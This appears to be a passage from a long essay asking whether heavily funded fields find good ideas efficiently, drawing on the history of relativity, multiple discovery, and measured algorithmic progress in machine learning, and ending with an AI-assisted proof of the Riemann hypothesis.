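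The link between size and disruption has other possible explanations. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that new fields explore widely until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more people. They found an effect of size beyond the passage of time, but could not rule out other causes. The disruption score also tends to fall when papers have longer reference lists, because later authors are then more likely to cite something on the list.

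AI may be less prone to this problem than most large fields. The 2021 blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* calls the study's argument very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a single researcher or small laboratory can easily test, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. By that reasoning, an AI method that clearly works in a cheap experiment should spread fast, even in a crowded field.

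## Relativity and other discoveries that no one else was near

When Greenblatt wrote that heavily funded fields seem to search efficiently, he named one possible exception, relativity. Albert Einstein published two theories of relativity, and his rivals were much closer to the first than to the second. Special relativity, from 1905, describes how observers moving at different steady speeds measure space and time. General relativity, from 1915, explains gravity as a curving of space and time together.

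### What Lorentz and Poincaré had by 1905

Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in the ether, an invisible substance filling all of space. The Earth goes round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so they expected to detect an ether wind, but experiments kept failing to find one. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley ran the best known of these experiments in 1887. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the physicist Michael Nielsen said that their result ruled out some theories of the ether but not others. Michelson continued to believe in the ether for the rest of his life.

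The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz accounted for the failures without giving up the ether. *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity* (Darrigol, 2005) describes a shortcut he used in the 1890s. The equations for electricity and light kept almost the same form for a moving object if he replaced ordinary time $t$ with a "local time".

$$t' = t - \frac{ux}{c^2}$$

where $u$ is the object's speed, $x$ the position along its direction of travel and $c$ the speed of light. Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical aid with no physical meaning.

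In 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that moving clocks would show Lorentz's local time. Suppose two observers travel through the ether at speed $u$, one a distance $L$ ahead of the other. They set their clocks by exchanging light signals, assuming that the signals take equally long in both directions. But the forward signal has to catch up with the observer in front and takes $L/(c-u)$, while the return signal takes $L/(c+u)$. The clocks therefore disagree by half the difference, which is about $uL/c^2$, as in Lorentz's formula. For observers 300,000 kilometres apart and moving at the Earth's orbital speed, the error is a ten-thousandth of a second.

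Poincaré published a short note on 5 June 1905, and Einstein submitted his paper on 30 June. Both had the full set of equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's:

$$x' = \frac{x - ut}{\sqrt{1 - u^2/c^2}}, \qquad t' = \frac{t - ux/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - u^2/c^2}}$$

Poincaré had made it a general postulate that no experiment can detect absolute motion. Darrigol notes that two other physicists had rejected the ether and that two had hinted that moving clocks run slow. In 1887, Woldemar Voigt had published equations that differ from the Lorentz transformations only by an overall factor. Physicists were also publishing often on the subject. Weinstein (2025), in *Convergences and Divergences*, cites the historian Gerald Holton's count of eight papers on it in one German journal, *Annalen der Physik*, between 1902 and 1905.

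Einstein's contribution was to derive the equations from two assumptions: that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers, and that all of them measure the same speed of light. His theory did not need the ether, so it had no "true" time for local time to differ from. Darrigol writes that none of the others "dared to reform the concepts of space and time". The physicist Max Born had learned the mathematics from his teacher Hermann Minkowski before he read Einstein's paper, but according to *Voigt transformations in retrospect* (2016) he still found the paper a revelation.

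Einstein himself later said that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905". He was replying to the biographer Carl Seelig, who had asked him about a historian's claim that Lorentz and Poincaré founded the theory. In the letter, which *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012) dates to 19 February 1955, Einstein said he had known Lorentz's work of 1895 but not Lorentz's later papers or Poincaré's work on the subject. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, goes further and argues that the real revolution was James Clerk Maxwell's earlier theory of electricity and magnetism, with special relativity as its necessary expression.

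Whether others would have completed relativity depends on whether that means finding the equations or also abandoning the ether and the idea of a single true time. Poincaré had the equations, but he kept the ether until he died in 1912. Lorentz later blamed his failure on clinging to the idea that only $t$ could be the true time. Nielsen suspects that Poincaré almost "knew too much" to give up the old view. If so, hiring more experts with the same training might not have helped.

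For a comparison with AI, though, the equations matter more than their interpretation, because a training method can work even if its inventor misunderstands why. By that standard, special relativity is a good example of efficient search, since two people reached the same equations within a month of each other.

### From falling bodies to curved spacetime

Special relativity conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance and so could in principle be used to send signals faster than light. Most physicists expected a small repair to be enough. *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories* (Norton, 2005) reports that Poincaré and Minkowski each proposed one, and that Minkowski calculated that his would affect the planets too little to test. No experiment was forcing physicists to look for a better theory.

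Einstein tried the simplest repair in 1907 and disliked the result. If $g$ is the normal acceleration of a falling body, a body that also moves sideways at speed $v$ would fall with an acceleration of only

$$a = g\left(1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}\right)$$

For a bullet travelling at one kilometre a second, the difference is about one part in 90 billion, which nobody could have measured. But the molecules of a hot gas move faster than those of a cold one, so hot gas would fall more slowly, which Einstein refused to believe. Norton calls his decision "overly hasty", because other physicists soon found similar theories without this defect.

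Einstein started instead from the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. A person in a falling lift floats as if there were no gravity, and a person in an accelerating rocket, far from any planet, feels a weight. His equivalence principle holds that no experiment inside a small closed box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. A beam of light crossing the accelerating rocket hits the far wall slightly lower than it started, because the floor accelerates upward while the light crosses, so by the equivalence principle gravity must bend light too.

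To turn this into a full theory, Einstein needed a way to describe curved spaces, and mathematicians already had one. Bernhard Riemann had outlined it in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published methods for calculating with it by 1901. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to this work in 1912. Two people who walk due north from different points on the equator start on parallel paths but meet at the pole, although nothing pulls them together. In general relativity, falling bodies similarly follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. Ten numbers at each point determine how distances and times are measured there, and Einstein's equations relate those numbers to the matter and energy present.

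General relativity became feasible in 1905, when special relativity supplied the last essential ingredient, and Einstein completed it about ten years later. That isn't a long time for an idea to stay unfound, but the case is unusual because so much of the search depended on him.

### How near Nordström and Hilbert came

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström took the conservative route between 1912 and 1914, trying to fit gravity into special relativity. His theory ended up somewhere unexpected. It implied that gravity changes the lengths of rods and the rates of clocks, and in early 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it was really a theory of curved spacetime. Its main equation,

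$$R = kT$$

makes a single measure of curvature, $R$, proportional to a single measure of matter and energy, $T$. General relativity also links curvature to matter, but with ten equations.

Nordström's theory was a serious competitor at the time. Einstein presented it as a viable alternative to his own unfinished theory in a lecture in September 1913, according to Physics Today's *The amiable Einstein and Nordström*. It later failed because it predicted no bending of starlight and made Mercury's orbit turn the wrong way. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. But Norton finds that physicists did not treat such details as the decisive test of a gravity theory until Einstein explained Mercury's extra turning in November 1915.

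Nordström therefore got remarkably far, but Einstein corresponded with him throughout and often supplied the decisive ideas. Norton suggests that "Einstein-Nordström theory" would be a more accurate name for the theory. Another rival, Max Abraham, designed his theory in response to papers that Einstein began publishing in 1911, according to the University of Helsinki.

The German mathematician David Hilbert came closest in time. He started serious work on gravity only in mid-1915, around the time Einstein visited Göttingen. He submitted a paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein submitted his final equations. But Renn and Stachel (2007) report that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper do not contain the explicit equations, and that his original theory was in many ways closer to Einstein's earlier attempts than to general relativity. Hilbert changed it only after Einstein's paper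 came out on 2 December. Because of the submission dates, historians had long thought that Hilbert found the equations first.

*On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute* objects that somebody has cut away part of a sheet of Hilbert's page proofs, so the absence of the equations proves nothing. This is a reasonable objection to one piece of evidence. But even if Hilbert finished first, he was working on a problem that Einstein had worked on for eight years, and he described gravity with Einstein's ten numbers.

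### History without the discoverer

Norton asks what would have happened without Einstein. Answering that means removing both Einstein and everything other people took from him. For special relativity, that leaves Lorentz and Poincaré, and Norton says few doubt that something much like the theory would have emerged. For general relativity, it also removes most of the apparent runners-up. Nordström's example shows that even a cautious approach could lead to curved spacetime, but Norton concludes that we can't know whether anyone would have reached it quickly without Einstein's prompting.

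In the 1950s and 1960s, Suraj Gupta, Richard Feynman and others showed another way to derive general relativity, starting from the quantum theory of particles and assuming that a certain kind of particle carries gravity. This suggests that physicists would have found the theory within several decades without Einstein. But these physicists already knew which equations they were trying to reach, so the derivation looks easier than it would have been for someone who didn't.

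Another way to estimate how much one person matters is to count how often several people make the same discovery independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection. Patel suggested in the Nielsen interview that when an idea goes undiscovered for a long time and then occurs to several people at once, some prior discovery it depends on has probably just been made. In Darwin's case, one such discovery was geologists' finding that the Earth is extremely old.

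In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, Robert Merton (1961) argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries seem to have only one author because everyone else stopped work when the first paper appeared. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

However, the historian Derek de Solla Price demonstrated in 1963 that a tally like this doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, then on average 184 apples are each chosen by two people and 61 by three, which is close to Merton's figures. But nobody touches 368 of the apples. Real researchers don't choose at random, and some discoveries are much easier to make than others. Still, many discoveries can be made more than once even if many others are missed.

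Merton's point about publication also makes sole discoveries hard to interpret. Suppose rivals would have needed another five years on average, a rate of 0.2 discoveries a year, but they stop after one year because the first paper has appeared. There is an 18 per cent chance that one of them finishes in time to count as an independent discoverer. If they would have needed fifty years, the chance is 2 per cent. A double discovery is nine times as likely in the first case, so it is good evidence that the idea was within reach. A sole discovery has an 82 per cent chance in the first case and a 98 per cent chance in the second, so it is only weak evidence that rivals were fifty years away rather than five.

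### Mendel and Shannon

Gregor Mendel's discovery is a useful exception because hardly anybody noticed his 1866 paper, so publication didn't stop the search. He crossed pea plants, counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones in the second generation, and worked out from ratios of about three to one that parents pass on traits in separate units. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same pattern 34 years later, in the spring of 1900, though historians disagree about how much each had worked out before reading Mendel.

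Mendel's idea needed only a garden and patience, and other good scientists came close to it. Darwin crossed two kinds of snapdragon and in 1868 reported 88 plants of one type and 37 of the other, but he drew no conclusion from the ratio. Mendel's case supports the inefficient-search view better than special relativity does, although few biologists were counting offspring in this way. By 1900 biologists had also seen chromosomes divide under the microscope, which made separate units of inheritance much easier to believe in. Mendel was far ahead of his field, but other biologists ignored his work, so it did little to speed the field's progress.

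Claude Shannon's case is harder to judge, because his 1948 paper on communication attracted attention at once. One of his results gives the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without errors,

$$C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $W$ is the range of frequencies available and $S/N$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second.

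Shannon named three people who had independently found similar formulas. None of them had his most surprising result, the theorem that suitable codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any transmission rate below this limit. Engineers had generally assumed that making errors ever rarer required ever slower transmission. So the theorem, unlike the formula, was apparently not a multiple discovery, but because it became famous, we can't know how long others would have taken to find it. The theorem didn't show how to build practical codes of this kind, and engineers came close to the limit only in the 1990s.

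### Relativity as a guide to AI

Only about half a dozen people published their own relativistic theories of gravity before Einstein finished his, so it isn't surprising that one person made a large difference. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. AI is more like gravity research in Einstein's time if almost everyone in the field works on variations of one approach and only a few people try anything else. Even then, the money available to whoever succeeds gives AI researchers an incentive to try other approaches, and physicists in 1910 had no such incentive.

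The analogy is closer in another respect, because the pieces were already available. General relativity combined a fact about falling bodies that every physicist knew with geometry that few of them had studied. An AI method that drew on a neglected part of mathematics or neuroscience could likewise go undiscovered even though all its ingredients had been published. Special relativity also shows that experts can have the right equations and still misunderstand them because of an assumption they haven't given up. But AI researchers can usually test an idea by running it. By contrast, Nielsen said that physicists had no clear measurement of time slowing down for fast-moving particles until about 1940, long after most of them had accepted Einstein's view.

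Other people could follow the development of general relativity because Einstein published unfinished versions of it: the equivalence principle in 1907, a prediction that gravity bends light in 1911, and a nearly complete theory with Grossmann in 1913. This is how Hilbert could catch up within months. An AI company might keep such steps secret. But Einstein's early versions had no customers, so they attracted little money and few new people. A half-working AI method that was already better than its rivals at something would attract both, although Byrnes doubts that early versions of his brain-like AI would be better than their rivals at anything.

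The analogy is weakest on practical effects. More than thirty years after 1905, physicists used special relativity to calculate how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases, but chemists had discovered the splitting by experiment. General relativity had almost no everyday use until satellite navigation. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground, and without a correction, positions would drift by roughly ten kilometres a day. The first GPS satellite launched in 1978, 63 years after Einstein's final equations. Relativity is therefore decent evidence that a short, feasible idea can depend on one person when few others are looking for it, but it is no evidence about how suddenly such an idea would make machines more capable, because engineers could build almost nothing new with it for decades.

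## What the record of machine learning shows

A better training method can save an AI company money within weeks, whereas engineers could build almost nothing with relativity for decades. Researchers can also measure a training method's value by how much computation it saves.

### One large idea and many small ones

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's error to its size, training data and date. They estimated that the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier. But they never observed a gain that large between two actual models, and their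 method could not show much about which ideas were responsible.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for those ideas by taking a small modern transformer and undoing its improvements one at a time. None of them gave as much as a twofold gain. Transformers appeared in 2017 and replaced LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures, including the one for the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

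Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. As developers use more computation, $C$, the avoidable part of a model's error falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$. The researchers measured $\alpha$ as 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times more computation removes 19 per cent of the avoidable error in a transformer but only 14 per cent in an LSTM. If a transformer uses computation $C$, the number of times more computation an LSTM needs to match it grows in proportion to

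$$C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in the experiments, and the researchers estimated it at about 77-fold for 2017 computing budgets.

At 2023 budgets, the gains since 2012 that can be accounted for total 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Because successive gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives the transformer 72 per cent and the two changes together 88 per cent. At a millionth of the 2023 budget, all the progress since 2012 comes to about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

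These totals are very uncertain. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and the researchers extended its trend to budgets roughly 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter narrower or wider, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930, the figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses. But the two big changes account for most of the gain under all these assumptions.

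Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, has since written for Epoch AI that scale probably explains much of the progress he measured. He doubts it explains all of it, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. He suspects better data contributed more.

The result partly supports each view. Most measured progress came from one idea, so it was far more concentrated than the efficient-search view would suggest. But the gains arrived gradually, because developers needed years to build the computers that made the most of that idea.

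### What researchers have added since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, who expects a new method modelled on the cortex, reviews the later improvements. He estimates that, excluding the transformer itself, the core learning algorithm has become perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018. That is about 30 per cent a year, far slower than a halving of computation every eight months.

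Byrnes thinks the faster estimates partly count the same idea repeatedly. Suppose laboratories had switched to transformers in 2018 and then trained ever larger ones until 2025 without changing the algorithm. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold with scale, researchers using the usual method would measure tenfold algorithmic progress over that period. A reader doubted that the estimates have this problem, since researchers can compare models from different years that used the same amount of computation. That comparison should work in principle, but newer models have usually been larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of scale and new algorithms in the data.

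As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, or roughly 600 times as much. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) supports the view that data accounts for a large share of progress. Patel and Han trained models using each year's published methods and each year's public text collections. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7 times more efficient. The models were small, though, and Patel and Han point out that many new methods mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

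A critic of Byrnes's post objected that the experiments he relied on covered only six improvements, while the field has produced more than 40. Hans Gundlach, who led those experiments, replied that they deliberately stopped at mid-2023. Companies may also know of improvements that outsiders don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading company often finds improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. At Ho's rate, a tenfold improvement equals a little over two years of progress. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts work that merely keeps larger clusters running efficiently, but he admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

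Other estimates of recent progress are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computation needed to match an earlier model's abilities fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for poor efficiency. But progress does seem to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to a 2025 estimate, the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in computation in the first stage of training.

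Byrnes concludes that once people know what they are trying to do in machine learning, they quickly get close to the best possible efficiency. In 2018, Christiano made the stronger claim that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the best results of 2017 in about three years. Byrnes agrees with him about improvements to an existing approach but makes an exception for entirely new approaches. The history of language models can't settle that disagreement, because it mostly covers a single approach.

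Researchers may also have found few improvements for small models because they weren't looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have developed methods that favour large scale because computing budgets were growing. If so, the slow progress at small scale is weak evidence of how many good methods for small models remain. This would help Byrnes's case, since he expects the new approach to need little computation.

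### How long simple ideas took to catch on

An idea can arrive late because nobody has thought of it, because most researchers ignore it after it is published, or because the necessary hardware or models don't exist yet. It is an unfound method only in the first case. The table gives approximate dates for six ideas, and the dates when they became feasible are matters of judgement.

| Idea | First statement | Feasible from about | Wide use | Main cause of delay |
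|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | 1969 | 1989 | 2012 | Found but ignored |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2024 | Not yet feasible, then hard to train |
| Residual connections | 2015 | 2012–14 | 2016 | Unfound for one to three years |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 | 2022 | Found but ignored while early results were poor |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2017 | 2022–23 | 2025 | Not yet feasible, because models were too weak |
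| Smaller models with more data | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | Unfound for about two years |

Rectified linear units are the best example of a neglected idea. A unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A rectified linear unit leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Kunihiko Fukushima used this function in 1969, but for decades most researchers preferred smooth, S-shaped curves. In a 2012 test by the AlexNet researchers, a small network with rectified linear units learned six times faster than one with S-shaped curves. Anybody training networks in the 1990s could have tried this in an afternoon, though the field was small and the benefit is greatest in networks deeper than those people were training then.

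A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. In December 2015, a group at Microsoft used residual connections to train a network with 152 layers. Researchers had used similar shortcuts in small networks long before, but the problem these connections solve became serious only when networks grew beyond about 20 layers.

The 2022 correction to model size is the closest thing in the table to a missed opportunity in a rich field. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised that someone with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. Laboratories spent the next two years building enormous models. DeepMind researchers then showed that the model and the data should grow at about the same rate, by roughly 3.2 times each. Some of the best-funded teams in the world had missed this rule,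 although it is easy to state. Ho and colleagues calculate that following it saves a half to three quarters of the computation in the largest runs.

Even so, they missed it for only two years. The mistake made little difference in small models, and finding it required a series of expensive training runs. At Ho's rate, a fourfold saving equals sixteen months of progress, so the discovery was valuable but gave far less than a decade's progress.

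Diffusion models create a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. When researchers described the method in 2015, a rival technique produced better pictures. A simpler version attracted attention in 2020, and popular image generators began using the method in 2022. The idea became useful only after further work, so it was partly reasonable for researchers to adopt it slowly, given its poor early results.

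A mixture of experts splits a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each word. This reduces computation by a factor of about two or three, but mostly in models large enough to spread over many chips. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model when, for example, its computer program passes a test, so the model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. In 10,000 attempts, a model that solves one problem in 10,000 produces a single success to learn from, while a model that solves one in ten produces 1,000. The method therefore became practical for hard problems only after ordinary training had made models fairly good at them.

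### Ideas that had to wait for chips

The field's longest delay was in adopting deep neural networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. The main training method for neural networks dates from the 1960s, and researchers had combined it with image-recognition networks by 1989, but most of the field took deep networks seriously only in the 2010s.

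Ordinary processors were badly suited to training neural networks. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and these processors spent much of their time moving data in and out of memory. Graphics chips, designed for video games and films, could do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

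For most of that time, then, deep networks were infeasible, so nobody had overlooked a working method. The delay in the last few years of that period is harder to excuse, because suitable graphics chips were on sale for games well before most AI researchers had the simple and extremely valuable idea of using them. But few people were working on deep networks then, so this is weak evidence about a field with thousands of well-funded teams.

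Hooker warns that the problem may get worse as companies design chips specifically for existing networks. She says developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Capsule networks, an alternative method for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that AI researchers use. Researchers could overlook a method that merely runs slowly on existing chips, because anyone who tries it may give up after a disappointing first result.

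### A crowded search for better optimizers

Optimizers are a good test of how much remains to be found in a heavily searched area. An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters during training. A better one reduces the cost of the first stage of training, which is the largest part of the total (more than 95 per cent for DeepSeek-V3). AdamW has been the standard choice for years, although researchers have published many alternatives that they claim are 1.4 to 2 times faster.

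In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, because settings that suit one may handicap another. They compared results at the end of training, because an optimizer that is ahead halfway through may finish behind.

Much of the claimed speedup disappeared, because many earlier papers had compared their new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole tables of parameters together instead of each number separately. Their advantage fell from as much as 1.4-fold in the smallest models to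 about 1.1-fold in the largest. At Ho's rate, a true twofold speedup would equal eight months of progress, while a 1.1-fold speedup equals about one month.

The efficient-search view predicts this result for a field where many researchers work and success is easy to measure. The approach behind Muon goes back to 2018, and a major model, Kimi K2, first used a version of Muon in 2025. That is a long delay, but the improvement was small. The comparison covered only models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and optimizers that somebody had already proposed. A parallel study by another group ranked the leading optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to how much text each group's models processed at a time.

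The poorly tuned AdamW is harder to reconcile with the efficient-search view. Academic researchers had missed a twofold gain in a recipe that many of them used. Companies that spend millions of dollars on a training run have much more reason to check the learning rate, so they probably lost less. But the episode shows that a field can publish many papers without searching carefully.

Changes to a network's design can behave in the opposite way, with benefits that small experiments miss. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models to test a simple addition called Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring pieces of text. In a typical academic experiment, with models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion pieces of text, the differences between carefully tuned designs almost disappeared. They became measurable with 10 to 20 times more text, and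 in models of 8 billion parameters Canon layers reduced the text needed for the same test score by about 30 per cent. Canon layers are a simple improvement to a design that thousands of people had studied for eight years, but the gain equals only about four months of progress at Ho's rate.

### Why record-breaking papers make progress look smooth

Evidence that progress is smooth often comes from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes Katja Grace's earlier finding that algorithms in areas such as chess and physics simulation improved in small steps, forming a fairly smooth curve over the years. Greenblatt's post on researcher incentives gives a reason to be careful with such curves. A team that wants to publish needs to beat the record, but after that it has little reason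 to spend months finding out how much further its idea could go.

His example is batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It was a major advance, and Greenblatt thought removing it would badly damage the networks in use when he wrote, even after retuning. But in the 2015 paper that introduced it, batch normalization lowered the record error on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, only from 4.94 to 4.82 per cent, so the record alone showed little of the advance. In the same paper, it let an existing network reach its previous accuracy in about a fourteenth of the training steps. Ho and colleagues cite a rate for image recognition at which the computation needed halves every nine months. At that rate, the saving would equal almost three years of progress.

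A single idea can therefore look like a long series of small ones. Suppose a new method could eventually reduce an error rate from 5 per cent to 4. Its inventors publish when it reaches 4.9 per cent, and nine later teams each cut another tenth of a percentage point by improving the settings. A graph of the error rate will show ten small steps, although the last nine depended on the first.

This makes smooth benchmark progress weaker evidence that each new idea adds little. It also matters for forecasts, because a company with a strong reason to push a new method as far as possible might cut error from 5 per cent to 4 in one step. Some large gains do appear at once, though. Greenblatt mentions residual networks, which cut the ImageNet error to 3.57 per cent later in 2015, as a likely exception. He also attributes part of the smoothness to growing computation, and that part would remain even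 if every team pushed its ideas to the limit.

### Whether the transformer was a jump

The transformer is the hardest case to classify. In the 2021 debates, Christiano did not count it as a major break because he thought the gain was too small. A critic replied that LSTMs stopped improving much beyond about 100 million parameters, so without transformers nobody would have built anything like GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The critic added that the longer transformers had gone undiscovered, the more computing power would have been available when someone found them.

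Christiano answered that LSTMs reached this limit at about the size people were already using. For a sudden jump, researchers would have had to keep adding computation to LSTMs long after it stopped helping, or increase their spending very rapidly after the discovery. He also thought the critic was wrong about what would have happened without the transformer. Researchers had been combining LSTMs with attention, the transformer's central mechanism, since 2014, so he expected they would have found something similar.

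Language models improved predictably with scale even without transformers, although others later argued that this began with transformers. In December 2017, six months after the transformer paper, a group at Baidu reported that the error of LSTMs fell along a regular curve as the training data grew. Transformers improved faster, however. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

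The size of the jump depends on how it is measured. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in computation (with a range from 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress. The 77-fold figure for 2017 equals about four years, and the 352-fold figure for 2023 equals less than six. None reaches AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. These figures leave out a practical advantage of the transformer, which can process all the words of a training passage at once. An LSTM has to process them in order, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle.

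The transformer therefore looks more like an increase in the rate of progress than a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues found that progress was noticeably faster after the start of 2017 than before it, though not when they split the data at other dates. The paper that introduced transformers also combined several ideas, some of which other researchers had already published. Machine translation, where neural networks replaced hand-built systems, may be a better example of a sudden change. Neural systems became competitive in 2014, and Google Translate began switching to them in 2016.

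More recent work suggests that the transformer was not the only good design. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modified LSTM reaches a lower error than a transformer for the same training computation, and that its advantage grows with longer texts. If researchers could have made those modifications in 2017, they missed a good method for about seven years. But that method would have led to models with much the same strengths as transformers and at least one of the same weaknesses. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, neither transformers nor three other families of networks could reliably answer a very simple question that required combining two facts, unless they wrote out their reasoning.

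## What AI systems have found in old problems

AI systems offer another way to find out what people have missed. If an AI system solves an old problem with tools that people already had, people could have solved it too. The length of the solution and the age of the tools then give some idea of how well people had searched.

Byrnes argued in 2025 that researchers can overlook a powerful idea for years, and added that the Riemann hypothesis might have an elegant proof that nobody had found. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with Claude.

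### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, Riemann thought, the function equals zero only where the real part of $s$ is exactly ½. The positions of the zeros limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of their number is wrong by at most 1.1 million.

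Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A written version ran to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, though Alpöge joked that it was more than 250,000.

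Other people soon made the proof much shorter. Within five days, a rewrite proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines. By the end of the month, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) had set out a more general result for human readers in about 690 pages. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. Much of the original length therefore came from haste, and Alpöge himself guessed that most of it was unnecessary. But a 690-page proof is still far from the elegant one Byrnes had in mind.

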